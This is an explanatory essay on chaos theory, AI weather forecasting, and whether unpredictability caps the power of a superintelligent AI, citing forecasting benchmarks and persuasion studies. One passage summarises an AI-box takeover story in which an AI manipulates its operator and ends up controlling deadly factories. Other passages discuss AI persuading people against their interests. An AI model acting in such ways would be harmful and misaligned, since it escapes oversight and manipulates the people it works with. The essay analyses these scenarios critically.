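The equations are a crude model of a fluid heated from below. The variable x describes how fast the fluid circulates, while y and z describe temperature differences within it. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, and the horizon formula applies, so sufficiently precise measurements could extend the forecast to any length.

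Lorenz went further in 1969, claiming that the atmosphere's prediction horizon stays finite however small the initial error is. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts of wind to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small ones change much faster. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes them completely unpredictable and spreads to eddies twice as large, and so on up to the weather systems.

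A simplified calculation shows how this can produce a finite limit. In the standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so eddies half as large change in 63% of the time. Suppose an error takes a time τ to spread to the largest eddies from those half their size. The step before that takes 0.63τ, and the one before that takes 0.40τ. Even an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

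τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddies they can measure, they gain 37% less time than from the previous halving. In the horizon formula, this means that λ rises as the error shrinks instead of staying constant. The gains add up to a finite time even after infinitely many halvings, by the same arithmetic as in the argument that an AI could go through infinitely many generations of hardware in two years.

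The limit depends on how much energy the small eddies have. If energy falls off steeply enough as eddies get smaller, eddies of all sizes change at about the same rate, every term in the sum is τ, and the total has no limit. In the atmosphere, energy falls off steeply for large motions and less steeply below about 400 km, so the finite limit comes from the smaller scales. Even this limit isn't strict, because friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre and λ eventually stops rising. But by then λ is so large that ten times more precision adds only seconds to the forecast.

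The meteorologist Tim Palmer and his colleagues call the 1969 result the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of 1963. Nobody can test it directly, because that would require an exact copy of the Earth with one tiny change (Selz and Craig, 2023, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). The evidence comes from theory and simulations.

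### Today's forecasts and the two-week limit

The usual estimate of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Critics have argued that Lorenz's 1969 model was too simple to give a reliable limit for the real atmosphere, and Lorenz later accepted this.

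More realistic simulations give somewhat longer limits. In some of them, errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. An ensemble's average can retain some skill for about 23 days because averaging removes details that differ between runs.

Meteorologists commonly consider a forecast useful as long as the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal normal stays above 0.6. By this standard, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, makes useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns up to 9.3 days ahead.

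Measurement errors are still too large for the butterfly effect to be the main obstacle. Selz and Craig estimate that it would start to dominate if forecasters reduced the errors to 10–20% of their current size. Until then, errors grow as in ordinary chaos. If they double every day, a tenfold improvement in the starting state would extend a 9.3-day forecast to nearly 13 days. In a 2019 simulation study led by Fuqing Zhang, such an improvement extended forecasts to about 15 days. Forecasters could still gain several days, but further improvements would add much less.

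### AI models without butterflies

A conventional weather model solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid. AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a short step, usually 6 to 24 hours. Repeating this step gives a longer forecast. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the best AI models now beat the best conventional ones on many common measures and need far less computing.

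Earlier researchers, including Lorenz, had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone. One estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years. It assumed that forecasters would look for a past day whose weather closely matched today's over a large area, and then predict that the weather would develop as it did then. A neural network doesn't need such a match, because it can learn how storms develop in one region and apply this elsewhere. The estimate applied only to the matching method, though people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on all forecasting from data.

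Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model, with ICON, a conventional model, to find out whether the AI model had also learned the butterfly effect. They ran both from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. The differences were as large as today's measurement errors in one set of runs and a thousand times smaller in the other.

With realistic errors, the two models behaved similarly after the first day. With tiny errors, the differences between ICON's runs grew extremely fast at first, as Lorenz's theory predicts, and slowed down after about two days. Pangu-Weather's differences grew at nearly the same slow rate as they had with realistic errors. After three days, their energy was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON, so the wind differences were about 300 times too small. If Pangu-Weather's behavior were realistic, precise enough measurements would allow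 forecasts arbitrarily far ahead.

The comparison covers a single starting date and uses another model as its reference. The most detailed ICON simulation, with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, took 1.3 million processor-core hours for five three-day runs, while each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 processor-core hours.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) extended the test to six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, tiny errors grew quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise. This noise was spread evenly over the map, unlike the errors in ICON, which grew mainly where it was raining. For two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

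### Why leaving out detail improves forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz's 1996 simplified model of the atmosphere, in a version with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 neural networks of identical design on different selections of data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, showed no butterfly effect. Training on the full data produced something close to it, but made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

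This is probably because a network trained on the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones without simulating them. Errors grow fastest in the fast variables, so leaving those variables out slows the growth. In the simplified atmosphere, such a network learned a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true one.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It has separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With one-hour steps, the growth of tiny errors looks more like the butterfly effect, but the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for 24-hour steps. Part of this drop may arise simply because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and each adds an error.

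Researchers disagree about whether the missing effect needs fixing. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), a study of four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, concludes that future models need better physical constraints. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply in effect that this could make forecasts of large weather systems less accurate, though they also warn that the missing detail may matter for unprecedented extremes and for simulations of future climate. A successful AI model can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how predictable the world is.

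### Fitting the starting state in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim thought the missing butterfly effect might mean that the two-week limit is wrong. They asked whether there is any starting state from which GraphCast would correctly forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

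The adjusted states reduced the average squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86% overall and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts stayed above the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and kept measurable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

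The method used the later weather to choose the starting state, so none of these were forecasts in the ordinary sense. The doubling rule shows how misleading such a fit can be. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and uses the results as the binary digits of a starting number, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sequence from that number will be in the upper half of the range for every head and in the lower half for every tail. The sequence matches all 30 tosses, but the rule can't predict the next one.

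GraphCast had less freedom than this, because the starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, since weather at nearby places and times is very similar. The average adjustment also made physical sense, because it strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which other evidence suggests the reconstruction underestimates. So some of the adjustments probably corrected errors in the reconstruction.

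If the adjusted states were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should help other models about as much as they helped GraphCast. In four-day forecasts, they reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

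Their November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakened the original interpretation. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state. Changing as few as 1,536 numbers in the model reduced the error at day ten by 71%. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state was wrong, the model was wrong, or the procedure merely found a way to match the known outcome.

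Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%, so most of GraphCast's original gain was probably specific to that model. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit on prediction, and ask at what point a meaningful fit becomes overfitting.

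Vonich and Hakim still consider it possible that small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the atmosphere would be more predictable than Lorenz thought. Useful forecasts of individual weather systems, made more than two weeks before the weather happened, would be convincing evidence. But nobody yet has a method for finding the adjusted starting states in advance. The simplest substitute is to add the average adjustment to every starting state. When they tried this in their first study, it reduced the error by only 1–2%, and they had calculated the average from weather they already knew.

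## Whether unpredictability limits what an AI can achieve

If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, no AI will ever forecast individual storms months ahead. Several writers have drawn a much wider conclusion from results like this. Wars, markets and elections may be as hard to foresee as the weather, so an AI far more intelligent than people might not achieve much more than they do. The argument goes roughly like this:

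1. Reaching goals that lie years ahead requires predicting events years ahead.
2. Much of the world, including society, is chaotic or unpredictable for similar reasons.
3. Beyond some level, therefore, more intelligence brings little extra power.

### Versions of the argument

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) starts from the idea that the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it. It uses the example of a chaotic rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 at each step. If the number is an object's position in metres, measuring the starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres allows a forecast of 49 steps. A million times more precision extends the forecast to 74 steps. Even precision near the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, extends it to only about 150.

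The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, but it acknowledges that a small advantage can matter a lot. A trading program that predicts the market five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate them, and a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time would win 60–70% of games.

Heninger and Johnson argue only that some tasks have a low ceiling, and accept that many others leave ample room to exceed human ability. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar kind of story, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on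 details too small to measure. This argument is convincing, but as AI Impacts acknowledges, few people's concern about AI depends on such stories.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to surpass people at work that others can judge once it is finished, such as software or the design of a bridge, but to have little advantage in setting a strategy for the next decade. They reason that errors grow the further ahead anyone predicts, until the best analysis is no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb. If so, people with AI tools could compete with an AI that pursues long-term plans of its own.

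As evidence, they cite the average scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive test, where the overall average is about 5 and the standard deviation about 2:

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |

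Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons. AI Impacts replies that companies may trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma, and that finding good rules of thumb also takes skill. In the table, the heads of larger companies score higher than the heads of smaller ones, which is some evidence against the inference. Differences of about one standard deviation among Swedish men are also a poor guide to what an AI far outside the human range could achieve.

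Barak and Edelman also doubt that reinforcement learning can teach long-term planning. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The agent reaches the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time, but the end of a 1,000-step task only about four times in 100,000, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Rewards for intermediate progress reduce this problem, and the tasks in METR's measurements have since grown from minutes to many hours, though they are still far shorter than a ten-year strategy.

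In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI can far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they expect randomness in the events themselves to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that limit. They make the argument easier to test by predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the human forecasters work in teams.

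### Steering a chaotic system

The main objection to the first premise is that an agent can act on the world as well as predict it. A driver can't foresee every gust of wind on a long journey, but stays in the lane by correcting the steering.

The rule from *Limits of the Technological Singularity* shows how well this can work. If the number is about −0.966, squaring it and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again, so in principle it could stay there forever. But each step multiplies any small deviation by about −1.93, so the number switches sides of the target and ends up nearly twice as far away each time. Without intervention, it soon varies across its whole range, from −1.9 to about 1.7.

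Suppose a controller measures the number at every step, with an error of up to 0.001, and adds 1.93 times the measured deviation to the next value. This cancels the growth and leaves a deviation of little more than 1.93 times the measurement error.

| Step | Deviation without control | Largest deviation with control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.019 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
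| 4 | 0.142 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.558 | 0.002 |

The number stays within about 0.002 of the target as long as the controller keeps working. The first correction is about 0.02, and later ones are at most 0.006. If the number starts far from the target, the controller can wait, because the sequence eventually comes close to every part of its range. It usually takes a few hundred steps to come within 0.01 of the target. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published this method in 1990, and experimenters soon used it to steady a chaotically vibrating metal ribbon.

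The controller can hold the number in place indefinitely, even though its measurements are ten million times less precise than those that allowed a forecast of 49 steps. This is possible because a controller can wait until the effect of an unknown digit has grown large enough to measure and then cancel that effect, while a forecaster needs to know every relevant digit of the starting state in advance.

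Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects later. In the early 1980s, NASA used the sensitivity of a spacecraft's motion near the Earth and Moon to send it to a comet using only small amounts of leftover fuel.

### When control fails

Control requires recent measurements and a quick response. If the controller in the example acts on an old measurement, it has to calculate what has happened since, and the measurement error nearly doubles with every step of delay. The number can stray about 0.05 from the target with a delay of five steps and about 0.7 with a delay of nine, by which point the controller has in effect lost control of the number. An agent that steers a chaotic system therefore still has to predict, but only as far ahead as the delay between measuring and acting.

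According to an engineering theorem, the controller needs at least log₂ 1.93, or about 0.95, bits of information per step to keep the number near its target. It can't do this if the measurements stop. AI Impacts similarly points out that people can influence the weather to some extent by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

An AI that runs a chemical plant can read thousands of sensors and adjust the valves within milliseconds. Changing a country's politics would be much harder, because the AI might learn the effect of a speech only days later, from polls with errors of several percentage points, and it couldn't take the speech back.

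Other agents may also push in the opposite direction. In the example, an opponent's push nearly doubles before the controller can cancel it, so the controller has to be almost twice as strong as the opponent. Disrupting a chaotic system is easier than holding it steady, which would help people who want to disrupt an AI's plans, as well as an AI that only wants to disrupt theirs.

### Plans that need no long forecast

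An agent can also choose plans that don't require detailed long-range predictions. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, instead of letting it bounce between the discs. A farmer who can't predict droughts can dig a well. Money, allies and spare equipment are useful in most possible futures, so an agent can accumulate them without knowing which future will come.

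People often carry out long projects by making corrections along the way. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, nobody could have predicted the events of the next eight years, but engineers solved the problems as they came up. The flight plan for Apollo 11 also included four opportunities to adjust the course on the way to the Moon, and the crew needed only one.

Someone reasoning from chaos would also have underestimated humans, who live in the same unpredictable world as chimpanzees but have vastly more power. A further increase in intelligence would bring little only if people had already found most of the regularities worth exploiting, and chaos theory can't show that they have.

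Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be justified only by going through a huge tree of moves and countermoves. They are right that such a strategy would be fragile in an unpredictable world. But an AI could also run a company in the ordinary way, by reading every customer complaint and changing course daily. Its advantage would then come from many short-term decisions, which is where they expect AI to be strongest.

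### How predictable society is

It is hard to prove that society is chaotic in the strict sense. AI Impacts thinks markets probably involve some chaos, but they are also hard to predict because traders who discover a pattern exploit it until it disappears. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and deny that mathematical models can capture such systems adequately. Researchers can test predictability more directly by trying to predict social outcomes and measuring how well they do.

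The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about each family, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

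The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. Even a model that explains 20% of the variation has a typical error only 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. A simple statistical model with four variables that an expert had chosen in advance did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, but they tended to be wrong about the same families.

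To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They divide the error into two parts. Irreducible error arises when families with identical data have different outcomes, perhaps because the survey missed something important or something happened after the child turned nine. Learning error arises when the data contain a pattern but include too few families for an algorithm to find it. Lundberg and colleagues expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

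"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the data available. A system that could also read a child's messages and homework would have a different limit, perhaps a much higher one. The challenge shows that clever methods can't make up for missing information, but it doesn't measure how predictable people are in principle. It also involved a single forecast six years ahead, whereas a good teacher sees a pupil every week and can respond when something goes wrong.

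An experiment comes closer to measuring unpredictability in principle, because it ran the same music market eight times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let some 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They assigned many of the visitors at random to eight separate groups and showed each person how often others in the same group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Information about the songs alone couldn't have predicted these differences, because all eight groups had the same songs.

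In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed new visitors false download counts that made the least popular songs appear the most popular. Many songs then rose or fell in popularity in line with the false counts, although some of the best recovered over time. Someone who couldn't have predicted a hit could therefore help create one. The economist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point more bluntly, that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

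### AI against the best human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has had a serious test since 2025. In ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The benchmark compares the AI systems' estimates with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

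In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. By July 2026, the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people.

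Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the matter, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* makes the fair objection that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers mostly have the shortest horizons. That is a serious gap for the argument from chaos, which concerns horizons of years.

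*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, suggests that AI systems and superforecasters may both be close to a limit. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters see the current market price, and the analysis found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. However, the price already combines the knowledge of many traders, so failing to beat it doesn't prove that nobody could know more.

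The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids using an outdated human score by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots in each contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the best bots as a team. A score of zero would mean the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
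|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four professionals still did better than every individual bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

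In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, cautions that such contests are less rigorous than head-to-head comparisons. The results are still better evidence than earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters, which relied on asking models about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting those claims because the answers can leak into the test.

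So AI has roughly matched trained people at forecasting but hasn't yet clearly surpassed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call their prediction about forecasting falsified. If the bots' scores stay near zero over the next few contests while the underlying models keep improving at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people were already near the limit. The change from spring to summer was too small to tell.

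Some evidence suggests that the limit is further away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. If geopolitical errors grew at a constant exponential rate, as in the horizon formula, extending the horizon fivefold would require an enormous gain in precision. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, so their skill must have come largely from making better use of what anyone could know.

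AI can also be more useful without being more accurate. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week. One AI system read PDFs of election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. A government could ask such a system thousands of questions a day, more than any team of superforecasters could answer.

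To plan, however, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Forecasting experts interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though they expected gradual improvement.

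### Persuasion

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might protect people from manipulation, but salespeople and con artists manage without simulating their listeners, by relying on regularities in how people respond. Small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that uncertainty about them typically grows severalfold in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would soon behave differently from the original, so an AI couldn't choose its words by trying them out on a simulation of the listener.

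Experiments show that AI can use such regularities too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more, which looks like the diminishing returns that the argument from chaos predicts. But training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, could make it considerably more persuasive without making it larger.

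In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. No system could have beaten professionals by so much if trained people were close to the limit of persuasion in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already criticised an earlier test in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to the 2026 study, since donors lose money but may be glad they gave it. For a stricter test, researchers would have to persuade people to do something they would regret, and few ethics committees would allow that.

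An AI that wants to persuade many people doesn't need to predict how any one of them will react. It can try several approaches on a few thousand, measure which works best, and use that one on the rest.

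## Arguments from irreducible and non-ergodic processes

Someone who knew the exact starting state of a chaotic system could, with enough computing, calculate its future. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the software Mathematica, argues that for many processes this calculation takes as much work as the process itself, so no AI could predict the outcome ahead of time. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further, arguing that nobody can adequately model the human mind and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is therefore mathematically impossible.

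### Rule 30

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that a fixed rule repeatedly replaces with a new row. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left-hand neighbour is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left-hand neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule gives:

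| Row | Cells | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

The centre column continues with 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and looks random. Finding its nth cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or 10¹⁸ for the billionth. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column, including whether every method for finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps. In the first billion cells, the column never settles into a repeating pattern, and 50.0025% of the cells are black. Wolfram also tried, without success, to train a neural network to predict the column.

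A very similar automaton, Rule 150, has a shortcut. Its formula is Rule 30's without one product of two cells. The nth cell in the column next to the centre is black if n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. A billion in binary ends in nine zeros, so the billionth cell can be identified as black without computing the rows before it.

### Wolfram's case

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram treats everything that happens in nature as a computation. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that a system's computation is typically as sophisticated as any that a person or an AI could use to predict it. He concludes that no predictor can systematically find outcomes in fewer steps than the systems it studies, a limit he calls computational irreducibility. He argues that science is still possible because every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects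 that someone can predict with less computation. Wolfram expects AI to help find more of these pockets, but he thinks irreducibility will always prevent anyone from completely solving science.

To illustrate this, he trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict how the patterns of another cellular automaton would continue, using 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Its predictions were mostly right where the pattern was simple, but where it was complicated they were often only roughly right, with errors in the details, and one early mistake spoiled everything after it.

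The network was small, and the experiment tested only whether it could learn a shortcut. Wolfram notes that an AI that can run the rule would predict every cell correctly, though this would take more computation. A language model that can write and run a program would predict the cells this way.

The principle is also a conjecture, and a weak basis for a limit on speed. Two machines that can run the same programs may need very different numbers of steps to reach a given result. If Rule 30 could run any program given a suitable starting row, there would be no general method for answering some questions about its long-run behaviour. But Wolfram acknowledges in the prize announcement that nothing would follow about one particular starting row, or about how long one particular result takes to compute.

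### Shortcuts and coarse predictions

Wolfram only suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible. A proof would have to rule out every possible shortcut, and the same kind of difficulty has blocked a proof of P ≠ NP. He says that almost all the lower bounds mathematicians have proved are little more than the time needed to read the input.

People have also wrongly assumed that no shortcut existed. Until the 1990s, mathematicians thought that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, although his method still takes at least about n steps. Another cellular automaton produces the powers of 3 in base 6, one per row. Someone who didn't recognise the numbers might run it for a million rows, but repeated squaring gives the millionth power in about 25 multiplications.

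Even Rule 30 has a partial shortcut. From one row to the next, the cell at a given distance from the right-hand edge either keeps its colour or changes it, depending only on the two cells nearer the edge. If those two repeat in a cycle, this cell must too, and its cycle is at most twice as long. The outermost cell is always black and the next two alternate. The fourth cycles through white, white, black, black, so it is white in row one trillion, since one trillion is divisible by four. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that this side of the pattern has a nested structure, and computed the 121 diagonals closest to the edge up to row 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. The method doesn't solve the prize problem, because the centre cell of row n is n places from the edge, where the cycles may be far too long to use.

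Coarse predictions can work even if no further shortcut exists. Row n of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, and MathWorld's *Rule 30* notes that the number of black cells stays very close to n. Anyone can therefore predict that about half the cells in row one million are black without knowing which ones.

Irreducibility also limits only how many steps a prediction can skip, so a computer can still predict a process by performing the steps faster than the process does. Wolfram suspects that the motion of three bodies under gravity is irreducible, yet astronomers can calculate the planets' orbits for tens of millions of years because a computer simulates a year in far less than a year. The limit matters most for processes that run about as fast as computers do, such as other computer programs. An AI might have no better way to find out exactly what a complicated program would do than to run it.

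If Wolfram is right, the limit applies equally to people and machines, so it doesn't indicate how far AI could surpass people at finding the useful pockets. In an earlier essay, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) also conceded that, although there will always be more to compute, people may not care about what remains, and AI might still automate everything they do care about.

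### Undecidable motion

In 1990, Cristopher Moore proved that the motion of some simple systems, such as a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces, can imitate any computer program. These systems are unpredictable in a stronger sense than ordinary chaotic ones, because almost any question about their long-run behavior is undecidable even when the starting state is known exactly.

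A version with two numbers shows how this works. A Turing machine moves along a tape of ones and zeros, reading and changing one symbol at a time. Starting from the nearest symbol, the tape to the machine's right can be read as the binary digits of one number, and the tape to its left as the digits of another. When the machine moves one place to the right, the first number loses its leading digit and the second gains one, which applies the doubling rule to the first number and reverses it on the second. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square. Each internal state of the machine has its own square, and the machine stops exactly when the point reaches the square for "stopped". By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether this ever happens.

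In ordinary chaos, the missing digits of the starting state are the only obstacle to prediction. Starting from exactly 0.3, the doubling rule soon repeats the same four numbers forever, so every question about its long-run behaviour is easy to answer. In Moore's systems, someone who knows every digit can still calculate where the point will be after a million steps. But if it hasn't reached the last square by then, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

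Most plans have deadlines, so this rarely matters in practice. An AI that manages a reservoir needs to know whether the dam will overflow in the next fifty years, not whether it ever will. Real systems are also noisy, and noise can disturb an endless exact computation. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, combined three trivial rules into Rule 110, an automaton that can run any program. Random noise introduced faults, and making the noise a hundred times weaker reduced them only about tenfold.

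An undecidability theorem also leaves room for progress on individual cases. The Busy Beaver problem is to find how long a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. Nobody knows yet whether some six-state machines stop. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a system that looks for repeating structures in such machines' behaviour, has the language model Gemini propose a rule, and checks the proof in Lean. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), the system found rules for 11 machines that had no documented analysis. Each rule covers many steps at once, so the system found what Wolfram would call pockets of reducibility. Nobody knows yet whether any of the 11 machines stops.

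### Gödel and chaos combined

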